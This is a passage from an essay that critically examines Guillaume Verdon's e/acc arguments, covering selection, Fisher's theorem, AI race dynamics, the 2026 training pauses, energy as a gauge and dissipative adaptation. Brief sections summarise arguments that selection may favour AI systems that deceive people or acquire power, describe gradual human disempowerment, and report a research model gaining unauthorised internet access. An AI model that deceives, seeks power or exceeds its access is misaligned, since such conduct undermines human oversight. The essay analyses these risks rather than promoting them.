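Verdon now puts the argument more bluntly, as "accelerate or die." The investor Joe Lonsdale had already used the slogan in the title of an interview with him, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, and Verdon defended it at length in 2026. He told Manifold that people either maximize their speed of progress or die out.

Hsu asked Verdon to imagine a world divided into two regions, one that slows AI down and one that lets it develop as fast as it can. Both men expected the second region to dominate. The first would become irrelevant, or in Verdon's words "you just get faded out".

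A region can fade out without dying. Suppose the two regions start with equal economies, and the cautious one grows at 1% a year while the other grows at 2%. After 500 years, the faster region's economy is 138 times as large as the cautious region's. The cautious region has lost nearly all of its share of the world's wealth, but its economy is 145 times as large as it was at the start. If the faster region needs its neighbour's land or decides to invade, the cautious region may well die, so Verdon is right to worry about large differences in power. But whether that happens depends on how the stronger region behaves, which we can't infer from the growth rates.

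Hsu joked that people who disliked the climb up the Kardashev scale could always join the Amish. The Amish, who restrict their use of technology, have doubled in number about every twenty years, while birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady. Verdon could fairly answer that the Amish are protected by a technologically powerful state. Still, recent evidence suggests that someone who wanted to pass on her genes and ideas would do better to join the Amish than to found a start-up.

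### What the slogan can and can't establish

"Accelerate or die" can express two arguments. The strong selection argument is that whichever values survive are the right ones. The weak selection argument is only that people who want their values to last should compete.

Verdon sometimes argues as if the strong version were true. He told Manifold that he favours longevity, but that if living forever were "evolutionarily optimal", we would already be immortal. Evolution didn't give us spectacles or antibiotics either, and that doesn't make us doubt their value.

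The history of the Moriori, the first people of the Chatham Islands, shows what the strong version implies. For centuries they had kept a law against killing one another. In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived with guns and began to take over the islands. Some young Moriori wanted to fight, but the elders held that the law was binding whatever the danger, and the Moriori offered to share the land instead. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. If survival settles which values are right, the invasion was evidence that the law was a mistake and that conquest was right. That verdict would also have to change over time, because the Moriori have descendants who honour the law today.

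The weak version doesn't have this consequence. It is a hypothetical imperative, like the advice to put a lid on hot coffee, and it is often good advice. A language dies out unless parents teach it to their children, and a political party that never campaigns loses elections. But Verdon can use the same advice to recruit engineers, and people who want to slow AI down can use it to recruit lobbyists, so it gives a listener no reason to join one side over the other.

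Sometimes competing for a value means giving it up. To fight for their islands, the Moriori would have had to break their law against killing. A person in that position has to decide whether she cares more about living by the value herself or about having someone live by it later, and she can't derive the answer from facts about selection.

### What Fisher's theorem covers

The theorem behind the founders' case for competition comes from Fisher, who stated in 1930 that the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time is equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time. The version in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* covers "any collection of organisms", and the founders apply it to firms, laws and cultures.

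In Fisher's theorem, "fitness" means success in leaving descendants, and "genetic variance" means only the differences that offspring reliably inherit. To apply the theorem to firms, we need to know how much of their success others can imitate. If one bakery outsells another because a road closure sent customers past its door, no other bakery can copy that advantage.

The theorem also isolates the effect of selection, holding everything else fixed. Fisher knew that the surroundings usually get worse at the same time, partly because competitors improve too. In a crowded forest, taller trees get more light and leave more seedlings, so selection makes the trees taller. But once they are all taller, each gets about as much light as before, despite growing much more wood. If the forest has no room for more trees, each tree still leaves one surviving descendant on average, even though selection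 has worked just as Fisher described.

More variance isn't always an improvement. In the earlier example, half the firms grow at 4% a year and half at 6%. Suppose we replace the 4% firms with firms that don't grow at all. The variance is now nine times as large, so average growth rises nine times as fast at first, and after about 35 years it overtakes average growth in the original economy. But by then the original economy is six times its starting size, and the new one is only four and a half times. The new economy is poorer at every date after the start, because half its firms grow more slowly than the ones they replaced and the rest grow at the same rate as before.

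So the theorem supports the modest claim in the *Notes* that a population without heritable differences can't adapt by selection. It doesn't show that markets adapt better than governments, or that societies should avoid regulation. Laws can vary too. In a footnote, the founders are excited by the idea of an archipelago of "network states", communities organized online that would compete for members by trying out different rules. Some of those communities might choose strict rules for AI.

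The theorem is also about averages across many competitors, some of which fail. Hsu pointed out that people worried about AI would accept as much variance as they could get if the risk of disaster for humanity were kept to a minimum. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions come from the same extreme events. He compared cautious people to savers who keep their money out of the stock market, so it is safe but doesn't grow.

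An investor who spreads her money over a hundred start-ups, each with a 1% chance of ruin, expects to lose about one of them. A civilization that takes a 1% chance of ruin a hundred times has a 63% chance of being ruined, and it has nothing else to fall back on. We can also often reduce harmful extreme events without losing beneficial ones. For *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) interviewed Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official. He suggested judging AI as we judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time and haven't crashed. Aircraft makers have kept inventing under strict safety rules. AI's harms may be harder to separate from its benefits, but Verdon would have to show that, and Fisher's theorem doesn't help him.

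Verdon told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralization but now thinks some balance with central control is important. His model is the US central bank, which sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He thinks that no regulation of AI is best until people understand how the technology works.

### If e/acc loses

The strong selection argument implies that nobody can yet know whether e/acc is right. The movement is only a few years old, and the competition between values has no fixed end, so accelerationists could dominate for a century and then disappear.

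In an interview that Manifold published in July 2026, Verdon said of the campaign against regulating AI, "we won, right? At least for now." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that less than three months later, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. If success made values right, this setback would have made e/acc less right. Verdon doesn't think so. He also said in the interview that without a counterweight to people who fear AI, "we would have pretty bad outcomes". So he would regard a victory for the other side as bad, even though the strong argument implies that it would show the other side had been right.

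He also doesn't leave the outcome to selection. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he says that ideas determine which technologies people buy and vote for, so "you have to memetically engineer culture" to get a better future. He told Manifold that his anonymous account was a character he designed to spread ideas, and he took deliberately extreme positions to balance the opposite extreme. This is sensible for someone following the weak argument. But if he chooses which values to promote, he must already prefer them, and he can't offer their survival as evidence that they are the best.

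The forecast has had a mixed record. Verdon expects people who fear AI to lose their influence on culture, but he also says that their school of thought led to Anthropic's creation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history. Verdon can answer that Anthropic prospered by building powerful AI, whatever its founders feared, but its caution may also have attracted customers and staff. We can't tell from its success which of its values the market rewarded.

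### The same pressures seen as a danger

Other writers share much of Verdon's view of competition but find it alarming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that we shouldn't assume evolution will keep producing things we value. He imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Humans spend a lot of time on jokes, music, games, love and conversation. These may have helped our ancestors attract mates and allies, but they might not help a digital mind support itself. Minds that did nothing but work could then multiply faster and displace the rest.

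Bostrom also considered minds that hand over one task after another to specialized programs, until nobody is conscious any more. The economy could go on growing with no one to enjoy it. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord reject this possibility, saying there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence because unconscious systems would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody knows what consciousness contributes to performance. But if the founders believed the strong argument, that whatever survives is right, their reassurance would be pointless, because it wouldn't matter whether the survivors were conscious.

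In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Darwin's reasoning to AI systems. Selection needs variation, a way to pass on characteristics, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that perform badly. Hendrycks argued that companies and armies under competitive pressure will tend to adopt the systems that get results, which may include systems that deceive people or acquire power.

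Verdon objects on Manifold that people who fear AI imagine machines as greedy humans, whereas current systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". This doesn't answer Hendrycks, because things can spread through selection without wanting to, as dandelions have across most of the world. A better reply is that developers choose which systems to keep, as breeders turned wolves into pets by choosing which animals to breed. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether developers select for something like the tameness breeders wanted or, as a company close to bankruptcy might, for whatever sells.

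"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that doesn't require machines to deceive or rebel. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, an institution that keeps spending money on human needs may lose to one that doesn't. People would then find it harder to influence the economy, the state and the culture, and each loss would make the others worse. Verdon praises capitalism for turning self-interest into "emergent altruism", but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think it does this only while the self-interested parties need one another.

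These writers can't derive their conclusions from facts about selection alone either, and they explicitly add the premise that human welfare matters. Their forecasts are similar to Verdon's, so the forecast isn't what they disagree about.

### Can agreements change what selection favours?

Bostrom thought that people might be able to control evolution if the world had what he called a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a world government or a shared set of rules with effective enforcement. Hsu and Verdon regard the need for such an authority as the main objection to restraint. Hsu said that if even Singapore stayed outside an agreement and kept building AI, it would win. So a world authority would have to control every laboratory, and whoever ran it could control everyone else. Verdon added that it would have to watch "every person in a basement" and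 ban whole branches of knowledge. He thinks that even if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would secretly carry on because there is too much to gain.

A simple example shows when he would be right. Two laboratories each choose whether to race or go slowly, and the numbers measure how well the first laboratory does.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory goes slowly | 3 | 0 |
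| First laboratory races | 4 | 1 |

The first laboratory gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Suppose they sign an agreement under which inspectors catch a cheat half the time and the penalty is 3 points. The average penalty for racing is then 1.5 points, which is more than the one point gained, so both do better by going slowly. The agreement only needs the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty to exceed the gain from cheating.

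Verdon's claim about secret cheating is therefore a claim about how large those numbers are, and there is historical evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The 1987 Montreal Protocol banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that somebody was still releasing one of the banned chemicals. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell without the involvement of a world government.

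Verdon dislikes comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, because weapons only destroy and intelligence is useful. The ozone comparison avoids this objection, since people valued the banned chemicals for refrigerators and aerosols, but it has other weaknesses. Manufacturers found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and a training run, unlike the chemicals, leaves no trace in the air. Large data centres are hard to hide, but if researchers learn to train powerful systems on fewer chips, an agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller sites. Verdon's person in a basement would then become a serious problem.

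But he can't object to all rules that change what competition rewards, because the markets he admires depend on them. A bakery could beat its rival by burning down the rival's shop. Laws against arson make this a losing strategy, so bakers compete on the quality and price of their bread.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They agreed with Verdon about this pressure but wanted to change it, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

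Some companies slowed down anyway. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security wasn't good enough by then. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

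These pauses count against the slogan if it means that any company that slows down will quickly fail. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to the article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. The rise suggests that six weeks of caution weren't ruinous, but it isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay, because a stockbroker recommended the shares that day and the company also joined a major stock index.

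The pauses are much weaker evidence that restraint can last. They were short and partial, and two of the richest companies in the industry made them. OpenAI was repairing its defences after a failure, which a company might do for purely commercial reasons. Amodei himself thinks voluntary measures aren't enough and wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. OpenAI researchers similarly want common safety rules, because they think careful companies will otherwise lose to careless ones. An agreement among the companies might also be illegal, since competitors who jointly decide to produce less can look like a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

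Rules would also favour some companies over others. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. He argues that big laboratories can afford to comply and small developers can't. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to a regulator to decide which companies those are.

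The companies paused separately, without inspectors or penalties, so their pauses couldn't test whether an enforced agreement would hold. The pauses also don't support Hsu's claim that only a world government could make one hold. At the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, Axios found that there were still no new laws.

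## The replies that treat thermodynamics as an outlook or a working measure

A defender of e/acc can stop trying to derive an "ought" from physics and still treat thermodynamics as a source of meaning and hope, or energy use as a practical measure of how well civilization is doing. Verdon has taken both positions.

### A way out of the rabbit hole

In March 2023, Verdon and bayeslord talked about the movement's origins with Marc Andreessen in a live audio conversation on Twitter. According to diyhpl.us' notes, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon described e/acc as a remedy for his own gloom. He said that physicists can fall into a "nihilistic rabbit hole" because the universe may end in heat death, a state with no free energy left, which makes everything anyone does seem pointless. He got out by understanding the forces that had produced life and intelligence. He also had talented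 friends who were depressed about the future, and he had heard of friends taking their own lives. He wanted to give such people "a viral ideology of positivity".

By the end of that year Verdon was calling e/acc a "memetic optimism virus", an idea built to spread from person to person. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people were living in a "vacuum of spirituality and culture", and his outlook serves some of the purposes of a religion. When Fridman asked about the meaning of it all, Verdon answered that "the why is thermodynamics". He thinks death makes room for youth and novelty, and he doesn't expect to fear his own. He also hopes that an advanced civilization might outlast heat death in some form by creating new universes and passing something of itself on to them, though he admits that this is pure conjecture.

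Some of the religious language is a joke. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which Verdon claims to be building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He told Fridman that members talk about thermodynamics as their god and sometimes "do cult-like things", though without ceremonies or robes. He calls the tone meta-irony, meaning the audience can't be sure whether the speaker is serious.

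The futurist writer Giulio Prisco takes effective accelerationism (e/acc) seriously. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he says that e/acc gives him the same feeling as extropy, a 1990s philosophy of human empowerment through technology that set his mind "on fire". He also connects it with cosmism, which looks forward to humanity spreading through the universe. He doesn't base his enthusiasm on England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. He suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's, so he could remain enthusiastic if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

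### Hope without a bridge premise

Hume's objection applies to conclusions, so it doesn't apply to a feeling such as hope. Someone who feels awe at the night sky hasn't inferred the awe from the distances to the stars, so she hasn't made a faulty inference. Verdon can likewise find the history of life inspiring without claiming that it obliges anyone to do anything.

But other people can know the same physics and feel differently about it. In 1903 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell considered the coming extinction of the solar system and wrote that we must build our lives on "the firm foundation of unyielding despair". Verdon was depressed partly by heat death before thermodynamics cheered him up. The physics doesn't imply a particular pace either. Prisco's favourite state of mind is the calm contemplation of awesome futures, which he suggests calling "slow/acc".

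An attitude also gives people who don't share it no reason to adopt it. If e/acc is an outlook, then a woman who prefers a quiet village to a galactic civilization isn't making a mistake, and Verdon can only hope that she comes to share his vision. He can no longer say that people who want to slow AI down are wrong about what matters. In *Ep 76* of his podcast, Lonsdale recommends e/acc as compatible with religion and other ethical frameworks. That makes it easier to join, but an outlook compatible with most ethical views can't help anyone choose between them.

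It is hard to stay within these limits. Prisco's statement that "we should align with the will of the universe" goes beyond hope because it recommends something to everyone. It therefore needs the bridge premise from "is" to "ought" that the outlook was supposed to avoid.

We can still ask whether an attitude fits the facts. Fear, for example, fits a charging bull but not a photograph of one. Optimism about the future fits if the future will be good for the things the optimist cares about, and growth in the whole system doesn't guarantee that. The world has far more chickens than it had a century ago, and their number has risen along with human energy use, but this growth gives a chicken no reason to be optimistic about her own life.

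### Does expecting a future help to bring it about?

Verdon's practical case for optimism is hyperstition, his claim that people make a future more likely by believing in it. The American philosopher William James gave a good example in the nineteenth century. A climber in the Alps who can escape only by leaping across a gap is more likely to jump well if he trusts himself, because doubt may make him hesitate and fall.

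It does so because the result depends on the climber's effort and the gap is narrow enough to jump. Founding a company is similar, since an entrepreneur who expects to fail will probably not start, and investors and engineers won't join her. Verdon tells frustrated engineers in large companies that they have more power than they think and can quit and build something, and his advice is plausible for this reason.

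He also applies the idea to disasters, and told Manifold in 2026 that if people stopped thinking about AI doom, it would become much less likely. His example was scientists who worry about an outbreak, create the virus they fear, and then let it escape from the laboratory. That could happen, and it is a reason to choose experiments carefully. But worry can also prevent a disaster. An engineer who expects cracks in a bridge inspects it more often and finds them sooner.

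Verdon accepts in other cases that fear can help prevent harm. In his account of the stagnant society that an asteroid wipes out, the people may have convinced themselves that asteroids weren't a problem. When Fridman suggested in 2023 that fear of a bad outcome could push people to build safer AI, just as a deadline makes him work harder, Verdon replied that "anxiety is good". So he needs a way to tell fears that cause disasters from fears that prevent them, which "believe in a better future" doesn't provide.

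The evidence about whole societies is thin. Lonsdale argues that inspiring science fiction came before the space and digital ages, and that the public soured on technology after the genre turned dystopian. But dark science fiction also came before the digital age. A computer murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and an overcrowded city feeds its people on the dead in *Soylent Green* (1973). The personal computer took off a few years later. Gloomy films may also reflect a public mood that has other causes, such as pollution or war.

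An optimistic movement can also put people off. Fortune counts the columnist Ezra Klein among e/acc's critics and quotes his October 2023 criticism of what he called "reactionary futurism". Klein wrote that treating so much of society with "withering contempt" would turn people against growth. Pollsters could investigate whether the movement's tone wins over more people than it repels.

### Why measure energy?

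The other modest reply is that people want civilization to do well, and energy use is a convenient measure of whether it is. Verdon told Fridman that energy is an objective quantity that "cannot be gamed". He contrasted it with hedons, imaginary units of pleasure, and with gross domestic product, which depends on a currency whose value changes.

He has a point about happiness. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their lives on a scale, and people judge by what they are used to. A government that wanted a higher score could pressure the people answering. A country's energy use is harder to fake because power stations have meters and fuel companies keep sales records.

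Even so, the numbers depend on conventions. Statisticians commonly count all the heat from the coal a power station burns, but only the electricity a solar panel produces. A coal-fired station wastes more than half of that heat, so a country that replaces coal with solar can appear to use much less energy while having as much electricity as before.

The comparison with GDP is less favourable than Verdon suggests. Economists correct GDP for inflation, though imperfectly. GDP also weights things by what people pay for them, whereas a count of joules gives the same weight to a joule that runs a surgeon's lamp and a joule that heats an empty warehouse.

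### What 140 countries show

If energy use is a good stand-in, people in countries that use more of it should live better. Jackson, Ahlström and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, using nine measures related to well-being. The study covered 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health*.

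The researchers looked at the best performance at each level of energy use, not the average, because war or bad government lowers life expectancy in many countries and would blur an average. On a chart of life expectancy against energy use per person, with a dot for every country, the top edge of the cloud of dots shows what the most successful countries manage with a given amount of energy. Where that edge slopes upwards, a shortage of energy is probably holding even those countries back, but something else must be limiting them where it is flat.

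According to Cool Coalition (2022), the gains in well-being from using more energy level off at 75 gigajoules per person per year or less. Jackson and colleagues treat 79 gigajoules, the world average in 2018, as enough. That is roughly the energy in six and a half litres of petrol a day. The average American uses 284 gigajoules, or about 24 litres a day. Chenghao Wang, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2022) that in most countries far above the world average, using still more might improve well-being "only marginally". At least ten countries have higher well-being than most others while using less energy.

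Verdon's measure works well below the threshold. In 2019 about 759 million people had no electricity and 2.6 billion had no clean fuel to cook with. Around 4 million people a year die from conditions caused by indoor air pollution, which comes largely from smoky cooking fires. For a family in that position, more energy very likely means a better life. Dozens of countries still average less than 79 gigajoules, so using more energy is good advice for a large part of the world.

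Jackson and colleagues say only that many rich countries could "in principle" cut their energy use with little or no loss. The top edge shows what is possible, but a badly governed country that cut its supply might leave its people colder. National averages also don't show who gets the energy. A country where half the people use 138 gigajoules and half use 20 has the same average as one where everyone uses 79.

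A defender of e/acc can make two further replies. The first is that some of the flattening may come from the measures themselves. Infant mortality can't fall below zero and happiness scores can't rise above ten out of ten, so these measures have to level off eventually, however much life improves in other ways. The second is that countries share inventions. A vaccine developed in a country that uses a lot of energy may save a child's life in one that uses little, so comparing countries could understate what high energy use does for the world.

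This second reply is good, but it makes the total less informative. If the benefit comes from vaccine research, we need to know how much of a country's energy goes to laboratories and how much to idling cars, and the total doesn't separate the two.

Verdon's measure can also be tested against the history of one country. American energy use per person has fallen slightly since the late 1970s, largely because efficiency improved. By his measure, the average American has made no progress in over forty years. He and Andreessen might welcome this result, since both complained in the Twitter conversation about stagnation since the 1970s. Yet in the four decades to 2018, American life expectancy rose by about five years, and the personal computer, the internet and modern AI all arrived. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit and took part in the conversation, objected that information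 technology had changed a great deal.

Verdon also wants growth far beyond the range of the data. Becoming a Type I civilization would require a 500-fold increase in humanity's energy use. Shared among today's population, that would give each person around 140 times what the average American uses now. Nobody has observed how people live at that level, so we can't infer from a relationship found among existing countries whether they would live well.

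### When the gauge becomes the goal

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Energy use shows why this happens. Suppose fuel costs $20 a gigajoule. A baker will burn a gigajoule only if it helps him make bread that earns him at least $20 more than his other costs. His fuel bill is therefore evidence that he has made something people wanted. Now suppose the government decides that energy use is progress and pays a bonus of $25 for every gigajoule burned. The baker can make $5 a gigajoule by running his ovens empty. His meter still measures his fuel use accurately, but his fuel use is no longer evidence that he has made bread people wanted.

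"Cannot be gamed" can therefore mean that people can't falsify the reading, or that they can't raise it without producing what it is supposed to indicate. Energy does well by the first standard and badly by the second. Bitcoin is a partial example. Its software pays people for computing work and makes the puzzles harder as more machines join, so the network handles about the same number of transactions however much electricity it uses. Supporters answer that the extra power makes the network harder to attack, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

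Verdon can exclude the empty ovens, since he told Manifold that the Kardashev scale counts free energy that civilization captures and uses "towards sustenance and growth". This qualification is sensible, but whether a use of energy meets it can't be read off a meter. Someone has to decide whether a data centre that generates advertisements contributes to sustenance and growth, and people will disagree about that in much the way they disagree about happiness.

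It would be safer to treat energy as one sign among several and keep checking it against the others. An early e/acc post that Fridman read out comes close to this. It lists increasing the energy humanity can harness and increasing human flourishing as separate goals, which would be unnecessary if either could substitute for the other. But it calls the goals interdependent and doesn't explain which should take priority if they conflict.

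### Does e/acc retreat when challenged?

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a common pattern of argument after the motte-and-bailey castle, which had a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend (the bailey) and a mound with a tower to retreat to (the motte). In the argument, a speaker makes a bold claim, defends a modest one when someone objects, and later returns to the bold one. For e/acc, the bold claim would be that physics determines what is good, and the modest one would be that optimism is healthy or that energy is useful.

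There is some evidence for the charge. Verdon had just recommended energy as the thing to optimize when Fridman said he was wary of reducing human life to an equation to optimize. Verdon replied that it was "just a statistical statement about the future", and that people have to obey gravity whether they believe in it or not. His answer defended a forecast that Fridman hadn't questioned, and the comparison with gravity fails because people choose what to optimize.

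In the Twitter conversation, Andreessen said that we need more technology and economic growth because without them people miss out on gains in welfare and politics turns into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon answered, "Nailed it." Andreessen's summary contained no thermodynamics, and an economist could accept all of it without knowing Jeremy England's work.

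Bayeslord said the founders were too busy to write long rebuttals, so they published their principles and left the details unclear, and that this vagueness turned out to "minimize the attack surface area". Verdon told Fridman that the jokes had acted as camouflage, since "it's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog".

Outside the movement, The New Atlantis judged that e/acc was clearer about what it opposed than about what it supported. Mindplex's *At All Costs* (2024) reports that the founder calls e/acc a memetic virus, while adherents call it an absolute moral imperative. Nobody has a duty to feel inspired, so an outlook can't be an absolute moral imperative.

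Members of e/acc reply that it isn't a single doctrine. Verdon calls it a "very thin cultural framework" and invites people to make their own versions, which he calls forks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has made one called d/acc, which Verdon describes as a middle ground between e/acc and the people worried about AI. The movement has no formal organization, so nobody can make every member defend the same claim. Verdon also said in 2023 that the movement no longer needed its camouflage and was ready for serious debate.

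This is a fair defence of the movement, since Prisco isn't responsible for what Verdon thinks and Buterin can't be retreating from a position he never held. But it doesn't cover one person who makes both claims. In the Fridman interview, Verdon offers e/acc as a thin framework and in the next sentence states its core thesis that the process is good. He also can't attribute the bolder statements to the character he designed, because he told Fridman that the two identities had begun to merge in his mind before Forbes revealed his name, and that "now it's fully merged".

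The modest claims haven't replaced the bold one over time either. The 2022 *Notes* referred to the will of the universe, the 2023 interviews mixed hope, measurement and duty, and in July 2026 Verdon again presented e/acc as a first-principles account of what is moral.

The claims differ on what to conclude if energy use doubled and people's lives got worse. Someone who uses energy as a gauge would conclude that the gauge had failed, while someone who takes it as the standard of value would have to call the change progress. Verdon's remark in 2023 that he wants humanity to flourish suggests the first answer, and his complaint in 2026 about human-centred ethics suggests the second. He told Manifold that he is preparing papers for peer review with researchers from the school of Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, and reviewers could ask him to choose between the two answers.

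## Does the second law give the universe an aim?

When Verdon and bayeslord write about the "will of the universe", they assume that matter tends to capture more and more free energy, and that this tendency amounts to a goal. They base the first assumption on Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation.

### The price of a copy

England's best-known result, published in 2013, is about things that copy themselves, from single molecules to bacteria:

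Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which each one reverts to exactly the ingredients it came from. Δs is the total entropy produced in making one copy, in units of Boltzmann's constant, including the entropy from heat released into the surroundings and any change in the entropy of the molecules themselves. If a molecule copies itself 1,000 times as often as it reverts, making each copy has to produce at least 6.9 units of entropy, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), a replicator's growth rate therefore depends on its durability, its internal entropy and the heat it gives off.

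In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), an early version of the paper, England calculated that an RNA molecule that doubles in number every hour and has a half-life of about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole when it is copied. Measurements of similar reactions suggest that it releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it at the same speed by the same reaction would have to release at least 16. This is physically impossible because the reaction can't supply that much heat.

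In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2015) reached England's underlying inequality by a different route and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. He says that a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. But the inequality only limits growth and doesn't cause it. An electric kettle, for example, gives off a great deal of heat without replicating.

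Even as a limit, the inequality may apply to less than England hoped. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, starts from the fact that every chemical reaction can run backwards. Suppose existing molecules in a solution make 1,000 copies of themselves a second, while the reverse reaction breaks down one. If the same molecule can also form and decay without help from another copy, thermodynamics requires the same 1,000-to-1 ratio between unaided formation and unaided decay. So if ten molecules a second decay unaided into their original ingredients, 10,000 a second must form unaided. Most new molecules would then form without copying, and it would be odd to call the molecule a replicator.

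Real replicators usually don't break down into the materials they were made from. A dead bacterium, for example, doesn't turn back into sugar and oxygen. Copying and dying are then separate processes, and Kolchinsky argues that no general law connects their rates. *E. coli* bacteria die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that figure for δ, the inequality requires each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy, but a real division produces about 330 billion. The requirement is so easy to meet that a biologist can learn nothing from it about how fast bacteria grow.

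### Which future is likelier

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a much larger claim, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The 2013 inequality can't support this because it only compares a process with its reversal, as does the simpler relation behind it. The founders rely on a later paper by England and his colleagues, "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", which does compare two possible outcomes.

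*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* works through the derivation and concludes that it is correct. In the derivation, if everything else is equal, an outcome is exponentially more likely the more energy matter dissipates, on average, on the way to it. But which of two outcomes is more likely also depends on how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily each could revert to the starting point, and how much the dissipation varies between routes.

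Suppose that dissipation alone would make a living pond 22,000 times as likely as a dead one, but the other three factors together would make the dead pond 160,000 times as likely as the living one. Overall, the dead pond is then about seven times as likely. So the founders are right about one factor, but they can't tell which future is more likely without knowing the other three, which nobody can calculate for anything as complicated as a pond.

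Dissipation may not even favour life. The essay's thought experiment places a tree inside a barrier that lets only radiation through. The tree turns sunlight into sugar, burns the sugar and gives off heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight warms the bare soil instead, and nearly all of the energy still ends up as heat. Mercury receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does, but has no life.

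England's theory also requires an outside source that does work on the system. The Sun does work on the Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing does work on the universe as a whole. A defender could answer that the theory only has to hold on planets to account for life. That is reasonable, but then "the universe" is the wrong subject for the founders' sentence, and whether a planet favours life will depend on its chemistry.

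England agrees that the details matter. In a 2020 podcast conversation, the physicist Sean Carroll asked him what rule requires matter to absorb energy as fast as possible, and England replied that "there is no such rule". He described a simulation in which balls and springs hook together at random while being shaken at a fixed frequency. The network often settles into a shape that absorbs energy from that frequency unusually well. But in other systems he and his colleagues have studied, the parts settle into a shape that absorbs energy unusually poorly. He calls both dissipative adaptation, because in both cases the final shape depends on energy the system absorbed earlier.

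The founders treat dissipative adaptation as a drive towards capturing more energy. The physicist who named it says that it can lead systems to capture either more energy or less, which is a serious problem for the founders' argument. He also told Nautilus that he hadn't yet been able to apply the ideas rigorously to living cells, let alone to stock markets.

### Thermodynamics and speed

The founders want to accelerate the process as well as follow it, but thermodynamics is a poor guide to speed. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, carbon has less free energy as graphite than as diamond, so thermodynamics favours the change from diamond to graphite. Diamonds last because their atoms would first have to break strong bonds, which almost never happens at room temperature. Chemists study the speed of reactions separately, in the field of kinetics.

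A slow step can prevent a favoured outcome from ever occurring. Suppose a planet loses all its life in a disaster, and life would need far longer than the age of the universe to start there again. The planet will stay dead, even if a living planet would dissipate more energy.

An engineer can speed up a reaction by adding a catalyst or heating the mixture, or slow it down by cooling it, as people do when they refrigerate milk. She can infer from the milk's free energy that it can spoil, but not that she should make it spoil faster.

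### England on purpose

England, a physicist and ordained Orthodox rabbi, faced grand readings of his work before e/acc existed. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, a character named Jeremy England has a theory that might make every religion obsolete. The real England objected in a Wall Street Journal article, reposted to a mailing list as *Proofs of God?* (2017), writing that the language of physics is useful but "can never address everything that needs to be said about human life".

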